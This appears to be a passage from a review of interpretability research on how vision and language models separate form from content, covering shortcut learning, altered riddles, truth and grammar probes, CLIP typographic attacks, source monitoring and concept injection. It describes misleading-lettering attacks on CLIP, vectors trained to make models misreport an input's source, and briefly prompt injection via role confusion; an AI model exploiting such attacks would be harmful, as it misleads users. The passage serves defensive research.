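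In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) studied networks that remove noise from images. They compared activations for two regions that were physically the same colour but looked different to people, and found the largest difference in the middle of the network. Switching off 140 units that responded to the illusion reduced the difference in a later layer by 43.8%, compared with an average of 4.7% for random sets of the same size. When they chose the units without using the test image, the median reduction was about 22%. However, inserting the illusion-related activations while the network processed a plain image caused no measurable colour shift in the output.

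A VLM could likewise contain an illusion-like signal that doesn't affect its answers, so the third stage needs to change the activations as well as probe them.

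## Whether language models separate what a text says from how it is worded

Text can mislead a language model much as a picture can mislead a vision model. A statement's wording, style and familiarity often correlate with its truth or meaning but don't determine either. "Paris is the capital of France" is true and appears in many documents, but some widely repeated statements are false, and a true statement remains true when it is misspelled or oddly ordered. Wording and style are also cues to who is speaking. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report that, according to their probes, models infer a passage's source more from its style than from the label that marks it.

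Researchers test whether a language model relies on form or content by making the same two kinds of change as with pictures. They change either the content but not the form, as in a fake illusion, or the form but not the content, as in photographs of the same bridge by day and by night.

### Who paid whom

An early test of the first kind used *natural language inference*, a task in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. Both sentences contain every word of "The actor paid the judge", so a model that answers "yes" whenever the words overlap will get the second example wrong.

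For *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test called HANS from 30,000 pairs of sentences in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The first sentence implies the second in only half of the pairs, so a model that treats word overlap as a sign of implication gets the other half wrong. They expected models to use this shortcut because it works so well in MNLI, the standard training set of about 393,000 pairs. Among the MNLI pairs with complete overlap, 2,158 supported the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it.

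Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, then a leading language model, were almost always right when word overlap pointed to the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it pointed to the wrong one. BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI questions but 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". People recruited online were right 76% of the time, and about equally often whether the answer was "yes" or "no", so word overlap probably didn't cause their mistakes.

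BERT may well have represented who did what without using that information. It does well on tasks that require telling subjects from objects, and McCoy and colleagues attribute its failure on HANS mostly to the training set. When they added 30,000 sentence pairs built like those in HANS to that set, BERT did very well on the test. But some of the improvement came from new shortcuts. In one version, none of the many passive sentences in the added pairs implied the second sentence of their pair. BERT then got 0% on passive sentences that did, apparently because it had learned to answer "no" to passives.

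Later models do much better on HANS. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) report in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* that GPT-4o scored 82% without seeing any examples, compared with 52–57% for versions of BERT. Adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score from 91% to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model answer "no" more often, which helps on HANS, so a better score on this test needn't reflect a better grasp of meaning.

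In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The models did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with even one, and the larger models did best. The researchers found almost no HANS text in the training data of two similar models they had built, so memorization is unlikely to explain the results. Gemma 3 1B, a very small recent model, still scored only 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

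Even strong models can answer many inference questions when much of the content is missing. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) describes a test with all the nouns deleted. The pair about the judge and the actor would become "The was paid by the" and "The paid the", and nobody could tell whether the first implies the second. On MNLI, GPT-4o kept 56% of its above-chance accuracy, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, kept 49%. Leftover words such as "not" may have given the answers away, or the models may have remembered the pairs. On ANLI, which people wrote specifically to defeat models, both models kept only about a quarter. These results show that other cues are available, but models may not rely on them when the nouns are present.

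### When the usual answer is wrong

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that Sunday is his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Sunday" to "Monday", which leaves nothing to solve. They altered 30 riddles in this way for *The Riddle Riddle*, modelling the method on Ullman's fake illusions. They gave both versions to nine models, ten times each, and to 100 people.

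| | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Real riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | – |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from treating a straightforward question as a trick question. The scoring was lenient because it accepted a trick answer if it also worked. For example, a model could answer that the horse was called Sunday, as long as its answer had the cowboy leave on a Monday.

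For the memory test in the last column, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version, as we would expect if the familiar wording triggered a remembered answer. But Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86% of the altered ones, so remembering a riddle doesn't necessarily prevent a model from solving its altered version.

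Another possible cause is that many of the altered riddles still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests that something needs explaining. People who read the same wording mostly gave the plain answer. But each person answered three real and three altered riddles in one session and could notice that some were straightforward, which was an advantage over the models, which saw each riddle on its own.

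Language models make similar errors on altered versions of famous logic puzzles. In the locker puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one, and so on. Each locker changes once for every divisor of its number, so only the ten lockers with square numbers, which have an odd number of divisors, end up open. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a version in which every second locker ends up closed, leaving 50 open. Google's Gemini answered "10" to both versions.

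The puzzle-makers were told to keep an altered puzzle only if large models still got it wrong, so error rates on that set would exaggerate how common the problem is. But Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with a larger set, the 149 altered versions of 25 famous puzzles they made for *Phantom Recall*. Eleven models were almost perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, often confidently repeating a solution that no longer worked.

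The models in the riddle study did not use extended reasoning, so the study can't show whether reasoning before answering would help. In one case from *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), a reasoning model did worse than a model without extended reasoning. The puzzle was the rabbit-breeding problem behind the Fibonacci numbers, except that the original pair was permanently infertile. The model without extended reasoning correctly concluded that the number of rabbits would stay the same. The reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth. It had evidently registered the changed condition, since it gave a reason for setting it aside. A single case can't show how often this happens, and models from late 2026 may handle such puzzles better.

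### Truth or resemblance to the training text

A model that answers an altered puzzle wrongly may still have registered the change internally. Earlier research suggested that a model's activations carry information about whether a statement is true, because probes could use them to sort true statements from false ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this information persists when the wording changes.

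They used three methods. One was a linear probe on the activations at the end of the statement, and another was a small neural network trained on the same activations. The third, called P(True), used no trained probe. It asked the model whether the statement was correct, after six examples, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers:

P(True) = p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(incorrect))

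The researchers applied these methods to ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. One of their four datasets contains simple true and false statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three pair questions with right or wrong answers. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, OpenBookQA requires some reasoning, and TruthfulQA focuses on common misconceptions.

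They then rewrote the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. These changes are supposed to preserve the meaning. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth value.

To measure how unfamiliar a rewrite was, they used *perplexity*. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually appear have probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

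perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N)

Perplexity is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to a text's tokens, as it does with unusual wording. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, statements had higher perplexity when their phrases were rarer in that text (perplexity and phrase frequency had a correlation of −0.69), so perplexity seems a reasonable stand-in for unfamiliarity.

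They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods reached at least 0.96 on the simple statements in their original wording. The AUC fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of this decline for five of the models, and a more negative slope means a steeper decline.

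| | Network probe, simple statements | Network probe, MMLU | P(True), simple statements | P(True), MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.29 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.49 | −0.54 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 | −0.70 | −1.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 | −0.64 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 | −0.37 | −0.92 |

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so the numbers are useful only for rough comparison. They also conclude that the decline occurs in every model, but Gemma's results on MMLU don't support this. A flat slope isn't necessarily a good sign, though, because a probe that starts near 0.5 has little accuracy to lose. They left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason.

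Why would a probe for truth fail when only the wording changes? In ordinary text, true statements are usually more familiar than false ones, so a probe fitted to ordinary statements may be detecting familiarity. Suppose the average scores of true and false statements differ by *t* because of truth and by *f* because of familiarity, measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, then

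AUC = Φ((*t* + *f*) / √2)

With a truth contribution of *t* = 1 and a familiarity contribution of *f* = 1.5, the probe's AUC is 0.96. Typos make both true and false statements unfamiliar. If this reduces *f* to zero, the AUC drops to 0.76, the value from truth alone. The AUC of a probe that had tracked only familiarity would drop to 0.5.

A model's correct answers don't guarantee that the information is more robust. When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, the AUC started higher but fell at least as steeply.

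### Is the probe brittle, or the knowledge?

A probe fitted to normal sentences may fail on reworded ones because it uses the wrong direction, even if the model still represents their truth. Earlier studies can't rule this out because they fitted a probe to one kind of statement and tested it on another. Haller and colleagues instead fitted a new probe to each set of rewritten statements, so each probe could use a new direction.

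Earlier probes had failed on negated statements, but a new probe fitted to negated statements did as well as probes had on the original statements. So the models did carry the information, and the earlier probes had failed to detect it. Even the new probes did worse on statements with typos, stray punctuation or Yoda's word order.

That weakens the reply but doesn't refute it. The researchers chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the rewrites, but a model may need more layers to process a misspelt sentence. The results for the two Llama models in the table are also hard to explain if the knowledge itself is brittle. On both datasets, the 70B model's probe results declined much faster than the 8B model's, while its own answers, as measured by P(True), declined more slowly. If the larger model's knowledge were more fragile, its answers should also have declined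 faster. The probe may instead be harder to fit because the larger model's activation vectors are twice as long and the number of statements is the same.

Unfamiliar wording can't be the whole cause either, because translation lowered the AUC sharply without measurably raising perplexity. Machine translation may have introduced errors, and a typo in a name can remove the fact being tested. Nobody tested how well people judge the same rewrites, and a punctuation mark inserted every five characters would probably slow any reader down. Given these results, the models' truth signals probably depend partly on wording, but the evidence is too weak to call their knowledge "shallow," as the researchers do.

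### Grammatical nonsense

Grammar seems less tied to surface cues. "The ladder admires the soup" and "The ladder admire the soup" are both absurd, but only the first is grammatical. A model that only detected oddness would have trouble telling them apart.

Li and Kim (2026) tested this on 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters, in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They averaged the activation vectors of grammatical sentences and those of ungrammatical ones, and subtracted:

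**θ** = **μ**(grammatical) − **μ**(ungrammatical)

They centred the activations and classified a new sentence **x** as grammatical if **θ**·**x** was above zero. When they fitted the probe to plausible sentences and tested it on implausible ones, accuracy fell by an average of only 1.06 percentage points. Across the models, the change ranged from a gain of 0.57 points to a loss of 4.34.

The small loss is less impressive given that the probes weren't very accurate to begin with. In the five models with the strongest signals, successful English probes averaged 66.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. In the smallest models, accuracy had little room to fall.

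In a second, more convincing experiment, Li and Kim fitted probes to grammatical sentences to which the model assigned low probability and ungrammatical ones to which it assigned high probability. A probe that relied on probability would have learned the wrong rule and failed on other sentences, but the largest average loss for any model was 3.19 points.

The signal was also fairly general. Probes fitted to one kind of grammatical error often worked on others, and in the Llama models they worked on other languages almost as well as probes fitted to those languages. The signal overlapped somewhat with plausibility and other properties that make a sentence more acceptable, but removing the shared part from the probe barely changed its accuracy. The researchers did not alter the activations, so these results do not establish that the models use the signal when they write or answer questions.

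The two probe studies are compatible. The implausible sentences had normal spelling and word order, so the grammar probes weren't tested on the changes that made the truth probes perform worse. The tasks also differ. A sentence usually contains everything needed to judge its grammar, but to judge its truth, the model must connect the words with something it learned elsewhere, and a misspelt name could prevent that.

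Researchers could also test whether familiarity explains the truth probes' results. They could train a probe to distinguish little-known truths from popular misconceptions, then apply it to ordinary statements. If it still scored the true ones higher, familiarity could not be the reason.

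## What happens inside models when sources conflict

When CLIP labels a mug "bottle" because of the word written on it, it may have failed to register the mug, or it may have registered the mug but based the label on the word anyway. The label alone can't show which happened, and neither can a probe, because the model may not use the information the probe detects. Researchers therefore remove, replace or add activations while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. If suppressing the lettering's influence is enough to restore "mug", the network must already have had the information about the mug, because suppression can't supply it.

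### Attention heads that carry lettering

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried this on five sizes of CLIP. CLIP's vision encoder has a vector for each patch of the picture and one extra vector, the *summary token*. Attention heads gather information from the patches into the summary token layer by layer, and CLIP compares the token's final state with the captions. Each head divides its attention between the summary token and the patches, in shares that add up to 1, and adds the resulting mix of information to the summary token.

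The researchers printed a wrong class name at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. At every layer they fitted two probes to the summary token, one to recover the object and the other to recover the printed word. The object became gradually easier to recover through the network. Accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, but it jumped in the second half of the network and ended above 99%. Something in those later layers was evidently passing information about the printed word to the summary token.

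To find out what, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained very little, and scored every head by how much it attended to that text:

lettering score = attention to patches with lettering / attention to all patches

A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest. The word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the layers containing those heads.

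A head can attend to lettering without causing any errors, so Hufe and colleagues tested the heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, by setting each one's contribution to the summary token to zero. They left a head off if this made the model more accurate on pictures with misleading words. They stopped once accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by a percentage point, or once ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 8 of its 144 heads, and no model lost much more than a tenth of its heads.

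They also varied the influence of these heads gradually by fixing the share of attention that goes to the summary token itself at α and scaling the patches' shares to add up to 1 − α. If a head gives 0.2 to the summary token, 0.6 to lettering and 0.2 to the rest of the picture, setting α to 0.9 reduces the lettering's share to 0.075. The higher α was, the less effective misleading words were, which is what we would expect if the attack works through these heads.

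In the simplified mug example, the lettering part has length 4 and the mug part has length 3, so CLIP labels the image "bottle". Halving the lettering part to 2 changes the label to "mug", even though the mug part is still 3.

On ImageNet-100 pictures with misleading words, the method raised accuracy by 17 to 22 percentage points. The smallest model went from 46.9% to 66.8%, and its accuracy on the same pictures without words rose from 74.4% to 75.0%. No model lost a full point on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures, though one lost 1.7 points at telling types of aircraft apart. Photographs with real sticky notes are a fairer test, because the researchers had chosen the heads using printed words, and on these accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points.

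The models still did worse on the attacked pictures than on clean ones, probably in part because the letters cover some of the object. Hufe and colleagues also tried using a text detector to find the lettering and blurring it instead of switching off the heads. Four of the five models did only 2 to 5 points better with blurring, so most of the lettering's influence in those models seems to have passed through the selected heads. The fifth did 11 points better, so the lettering must have affected it through other routes as well. Blurring is therefore the better defence, although it has to process every picture and reveals less about the network.

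Switching off the heads also made the models 8 to 30 points worse at recognizing words, so the heads are part of how CLIP reads and not a malfunction. The experiment supports the claim that CLIP processes objects and lettering through partly separate pathways, and that the lettering often determines the output even when the network has registered the object. It doesn't show that CLIP represents the word as merely a word, because switching off the heads reduces the model's information about the text without making it detect a conflict.

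### Finding the heads without labels

In two studies from 2026, one team looked for the lettering heads in other ways. For *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues sampled random directions in each head's output and used gradients to measure how much patches with lettering contributed to them. The method needed no class labels, only 1,280 pictures with added text and less than a minute of computing per model.

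In the November study, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder to split each head's output into features. They then compared the pictures that activated each feature. Pictures that look alike, such as a set of Siamese cats, suggest that the feature responds to an object. If the pictures share only similar lettering, the feature probably responds to lettering. The *clarity score* measures how alike the pictures are, and heads with low scores are the ones to suppress.

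The table gives average accuracy across the five sizes of CLIP. RTA-100 and PAINT are sets of pictures with misleading labels.

| | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| Hufe and colleagues | 81.0% | 68.5% | 72.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, July | 81.0% | 71.7% | 74.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, November, clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.9% |
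| The same, suppressing heads only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% |

PAINT has only 110 pictures, so small differences in its column mean little. The largest gain in the November study was 46.9 points, for one model on one test. More importantly, three ways of choosing heads gave similar results, so the recovery probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one selection method.

For the last row, the researchers recorded each head's normal strength on pictures without text and suppressed the head only when its output exceeded that by a set margin, since the output is usually stronger when there is lettering to read. With heads chosen by clarity score, this cut the average loss on ordinary pictures from 1.0 points to 0.2. The worst loss for any model, 2.9 points in the largest one, fell to 0.4.

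Results for full VLMs are much weaker. In the July study, Liu and colleagues switched off lettering heads in the vision encoders of seven VLMs and asked questions about pictures with misleading text. Accuracy rose by 0.01 to 1.7 points, which they describe as substantial in their abstract. Hufe and colleagues had anticipated the difficulty, since many VLMs pass the patch vectors to the language model, so the lettering can reach it without going through a summary token. The separation found in CLIP may not exist in a usable form in these systems, or the method may have picked the wrong heads.

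### The picture or the caption

A VLM also has to keep track of which information came from the picture and which from the accompanying text. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, call this *source-modality monitoring*. They gave 11 open VLMs a photograph with a caption for a completely different scene, and asked either what was in the image or what the caption said. Neither source is wrong, so the test measures only whether the model takes its answer from the right one. They scored the answers that clearly came from one source or the other:

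selectivity = share from the requested source − share from the other source

A score of 1 means every answer came from the requested source, 0 means the request made no difference, and −1 means every answer came from the wrong source. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1. Many smaller models were unreliable, and one older model scored below zero. Even the good models made some mistakes. When asked for the caption, Qwen once gave the words on a building in the photograph.

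A model could use two kinds of signal to tell the sources apart. Structural signals are markers, such as the special tokens that some VLMs place around an image, or the word "Caption:" before the text. Semantic signals come from the content itself. Vectors for image patches differ so much from vectors for words that a probe could tell them apart almost perfectly before the language model had processed either.

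To separate the two signals, Hua and colleagues tested the best model from each of three families. They either removed the markers or swapped them so that "Caption:" came before the image.

| | Expected if only markers matter | Expected if only content matters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers removed | About 0 | No change | Lower, but well above 0 |
| Markers swapped | About −1 | No change | Lower, but still above 0 |

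The models therefore used both signals but relied more on content when the two conflicted. An inability to follow labels doesn't explain this, since Gemma and Qwen were nearly perfect when the researchers named the sources "Dax" and "Wug" and asked about one of them.

The averages hide a large difference between the two questions. Without proper markers, the models still answered well about the image, but selectivity for the caption fell to about zero, so about half the answers described the picture instead. An image is recognizable without a label, but a short sentence isn't recognizable as a caption. To test this explanation, Hua and colleagues called the sentence a "text" or a "document" instead. Removing or swapping the markers made little difference for "text" but a large one for "document". So the models go by content when the word in the question names a distinctive kind of input,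 and rely on markers otherwise. This fits Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's finding that language models infer who wrote a passage more from its style than from its label.

The next experiment examined where the markers' information goes. The researchers ran a model normally and saved its activations for the image and the caption. They then ran it without markers but inserted the saved activations. Selectivity for captions rose from about zero to about 0.6 in Gemma and Qwen, which corresponds to 80% of answers coming from the right source. So by the time the model answers, the caption's own activations contain some information that it was labelled a caption.

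Finally, they trained vectors to add to the markers' activations so that the models would report the wrong source. In Qwen this pushed selectivity close to −1 at many depths, though it worked less well in the later layers. The answers also became garbled. Gemma, for example, produced "Yellow waiting at stop benches some". In two of the three models, vectors added at unrelated positions also had a sizeable effect, though usually a smaller one. The removal and swapping experiments are better evidence of what a model relies on, because a vector trained to cause errors may work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

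### Did the model see it or think it?

An image and a caption are both inputs, but people also have to distinguish what they perceived from what they only imagined. Psychologists call this *reality monitoring* and often test it by showing people some words, having them make up others, and later asking which were which.

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted this test for six language models. In each pair of words, either the researchers supplied the second word or the model produced it. When asked immediately, the models recognized all of their own words. After a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified the source of 66% of the supplied words and 48% of their own. Their average of 57% was not much better than guessing, and they were biased towards answering that a word had been supplied. The conversation records who produced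 each word, so the test measures how well a model uses that record. It can't show whether a model has any internal sign that a word was its own.

To test for an internal sign, researchers need an internal state that they know about but the text doesn't reveal. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) created such states in Anthropic's Claude models by *concept injection*. He recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about a word such as "dust", subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting vector to the activations in a different conversation. In that conversation, he told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

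At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own output. Injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

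In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept into models while they read an unrelated sentence. The models could often name the concept and still copy the sentence correctly, so they weren't simply treating the concept as part of the text. But at high injection strengths, they sometimes failed to keep the two separate. After a strong injection of "dust", one model mentioned a faint speck of dust as if it were there.

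### Injecting concepts into vision-language models

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, brought this method to six open VLMs in November. If **h** is the activation vector at some position and **v** is a vector of length 1 for a concept, the injection replaces **h** with

**h** + α‖**h**‖**v**

With α = 0.2 (unrelated to the α for attention), the added vector is a fifth as long as the original activation. In the main experiment, the researchers injected the concept only at the positions where the model writes its answer, so the injection couldn't affect how the model processed the picture or the question.

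The researchers told the model that they might inject thoughts, and that an injected thought is separate from the image. The model then filled in three fields: the main object it saw, whether a thought had been injected, and one word for the thought. If the image showed a laptop and the injected thought was "airplane", the correct answers were "laptop", "yes" and "airplane". To succeed, a model had to report an injection, name the concept as the thought, and not also list it as something it saw.

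With a blank grey image, Gemma-3-27B succeeded for 34.7% of 150 concepts. Several controls address other ways of getting this result.

| Control | Alternative it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | False alarms | 3 reports of an injection in 972 trials |
| Random vector of the same relative length | Noticing any disturbance | No reports in 150 trials |
| Answers compared with an unrelated concept | Lucky matches | 0% |
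| Same injection, but the prompt asks for the first word that comes to mind | The vector simply pushes the word into the answer | 3.3% named the exact word, against 31.3% in the main task |
| Unrelated factual questions | A general push towards "yes" | None of 100 correct "no" answers changed |

The fourth control matters most because *steering* a model, which means adding a vector to change what it writes, may make it name a concept without registering anything unusual. Gemma named the concept far more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for any word, so steering alone doesn't explain its success. The comparison is imperfect because the two prompts ask for different things, and a request for any word leaves room for other answers.

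None of the other five models passed this control. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections but named the exact concept in only 3.3% of trials, less often than under steering alone (8.7%). LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't follow the format of the steering prompt, so no comparison was possible. InternVL3.5-8B reported an injected thought for 150 of 151 pictures when nothing had been injected, often giving a word associated with the pictured object, such as "ripe" for an apple.

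### How the source gets lost

Gemma's success rate for the injected concept fell from 34.7% with nothing to see to 2.7% with an unrelated object in view, although it usually named the object correctly. It reported an injection in 15.3% of trials, down from 44.7%. Real photographs had the same effect. Injecting the concept four layers earlier kept detection at 45% with an object in view, but the model got both the object and the concept right only 9% of the time.

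With the blank image, Gemma reported the injected concept as something it saw in 0% of trials at α = 0.1, 23% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4, so stronger injections didn't make the thought easier to recognize as a thought. The prompt's wording mattered as much. Without the sentence explaining that thoughts are separate from the image, successes fell to 10.0% and Gemma reported the concept as seen in 65% of trials. When the question about the injection came before the question about what was in the image, Gemma never reported an injection.

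Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that in this last case the concept was still available. They took the difference between activations from trials in which the model leaned towards "yes" and those in which it leaned towards "no". Adding this difference at a later layer raised the success rate from 0% to 38.7%. The added vector contained nothing about which concept they had injected, so the model must have retained the concept but failed to report it. Under another prompt, the same vector produced many more "yes" answers but hardly any successes, and in 49% of trials the model still attributed the concept to the wrong source, describing it as something seen.

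Another experiment tested at which layer a picture begins to interfere, by replacing its activations with those of the blank image from a given layer onward. Starting the replacement at layer 5 or 15 restored the success rate to about 33%. Starting at layer 25 or later left it below 3%, and the model reported seeing the injected concept in 69–77% of trials. By layer 25, the model may have already registered that there is an object to report, and the injection then determines which object it reports, but the experiment didn't measure this directly.

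Injecting vectors at the image patches, this time computed from pictures of each concept, had a different effect. Gemma reported the concept as seen in nearly half of trials and almost never as injected. It is debatable whether this is a mistake. If the vector recreates the activations that a picture of a pizza would cause, in the same place, nothing inside the model may reveal the difference. The errors with injections at the answer positions are stronger evidence of poor reality monitoring, because no picture puts its content there directly.

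These visual injections also changed ordinary descriptions. The researchers took 108 photographs, chose an object that was absent from each, and asked for a one-sentence caption with a prompt that didn't mention thoughts. Gemma never mentioned the absent object without an injection, but did so in 87% of captions after an injection at the image patches. Injecting at the answer positions instead produced mentions in 5% of captions at α = 0.2 and 42% at α = 0.4. When asked directly whether the object was in the image, however, the model answered "yes" only 12–19% of the time after an injection, compared with 7% before. Injecting an unrelated concept had a similar effect on these answers. A model can therefore mention an object in a caption but usually answer "no" when asked whether it is there, so a test that uses only captions or only direct questions would misrepresent the model's reliability.

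The results support the narrow claim that Gemma-3-27B can sometimes identify content placed in its activations, but that its reports of where the content came from are fragile. They don't show how often VLMs confuse the two sources in normal use, which involves no injected vectors. Natural errors may be weaker, more diffuse or spread over many layers. To find out whether they arise in the same way, researchers could collect captions in which a model mentions an absent object without any injection, and check whether the activations at the image patches already point in that object's direction. If they do, and if removing that part of the activations removes the object from the caption, the injected errors would be a good model of the natural ones.

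## Whether illusion reports are evidence of experience

A VLM could pass or fail any of the tests described so far without experiencing anything. For people, an illusion is partly an experience, because there is something it is like to see the Ebbinghaus circles as unequal. Philosophers call such felt qualities *qualia*. Some researchers have asked whether a machine that reports the same illusions as people must also have qualia.

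### A test made of new illusions

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2017), in *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents*, proposed a test for this, which works as follows:

1. Make a new illusion that the system has never met and can't look up.
2. Show it to the system with a multiple-choice question about what it experiences, such as how many curved lines it sees.
3. Compare the answer with the one people give.
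4. Repeat with other illusions until lucky guessing is no longer plausible.

Each humanlike answer counts as evidence of experience, but a wrong answer doesn't count against it, because the system might have experiences of some other kind.

The illusions have to be new because a system that had read about a figure could give the human answer from memory. Ullman's fake illusions deal with the same problem by making the remembered answer wrong, whereas Yampolskiy wants figures that have no answer to remember. He compares his test to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Only a system that undergoes the illusion is supposed to find the human answer, just as only a visitor who solves a CAPTCHA gets the information hidden in it.

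That requires the human answer to differ from what measurement would find. Yampolskiy's example of a drawing that can be seen as two faces or a vase doesn't meet this condition, because a system could recognize both shapes without any illusion. Straight lines that look curved would work better.

Repeating the test deals well with guessing. With four options per question, the chance of guessing ten human answers in a row is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. But guessing is only one alternative to experience. The general rule for updating on an answer is

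odds of experience after = odds before × P(answer | experience) / P(answer | no experience)

If a system without experience would be as likely to give the human answer as a system with experience, the fraction is 1. The odds then don't change, however many questions the system answers.

### A bias without an experience

Such systems seem easy to build. The small noise-removing networks described earlier gave identical greys different values, and so does the one-line averaging formula that explains why. A spreadsheet using that formula would give the same answers as people for some new brightness illusions, but few people would conclude that the spreadsheet sees anything.

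Yampolskiy accepts much of this conclusion. He cites networks that reproduce the Müller-Lyer illusion and infers that even simple AI systems of 2017 were "rudimentary conscious". He considers experience an unintended side effect of computing, like heat. He defines a conscious agent as one that can experience at least some illusions, broadly understood.

But the definition doesn't answer the objection. It applies only to systems that *experience* an illusion, and the dispute is whether a network does that or merely computes a wrong value. Yampolskiy says it is hard to tell an illusion from an error in an artificial system. He also notes that if every computation produced qualia, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness would amount to panpsychism, on which experience is everywhere. Every computer would then have experience, and there would be no need for a test to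 detect it.

### Learned answers and unfamiliar minds

A system might also report an illusion by predicting what a person would say. Yampolskiy replies that if a system contains a model of a human mind, and running that model generates experiences, then the whole system has them. This may be right about a detailed simulation of someone seeing the figure, but a system can predict the answer with much less. It could apply the rule that a circle among small ones looks bigger, which involves no simulated viewer. Watanabe could not rule out that the Claude models' answers came from this rule. To exclude such rules, a test needs a new kind of figure, not just a new drawing of a familiar one.

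*The Pretty Hard Problem and Robot Consciousness* describes a human version of the problem using "sensory mimics", hypothetical people who receive only symbolic descriptions in place of sight or hearing, yet behave as if they had the missing sense. If the descriptions included how a figure looks to others, a blind mimic could pass Yampolskiy's test for visual experience.

The test may also miss conscious systems whose illusions differ from ours. Yampolskiy grants that a system with sufficiently different experiences would not pass, and suggests that researchers could in principle design tests for qualia that people lack. Such tests would have no human answers for comparison. *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence* (Pittman and Hanks, 2020) identifies a related assumption across the field, that machine consciousness will show itself in ways people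 can recognize. Even among people, susceptibility to illusions is an imperfect guide to experience. Four-year-olds barely fell for one version of the Ebbinghaus illusion, and nobody takes this as a sign that they experience less than adults.

### A monitor between perception and belief

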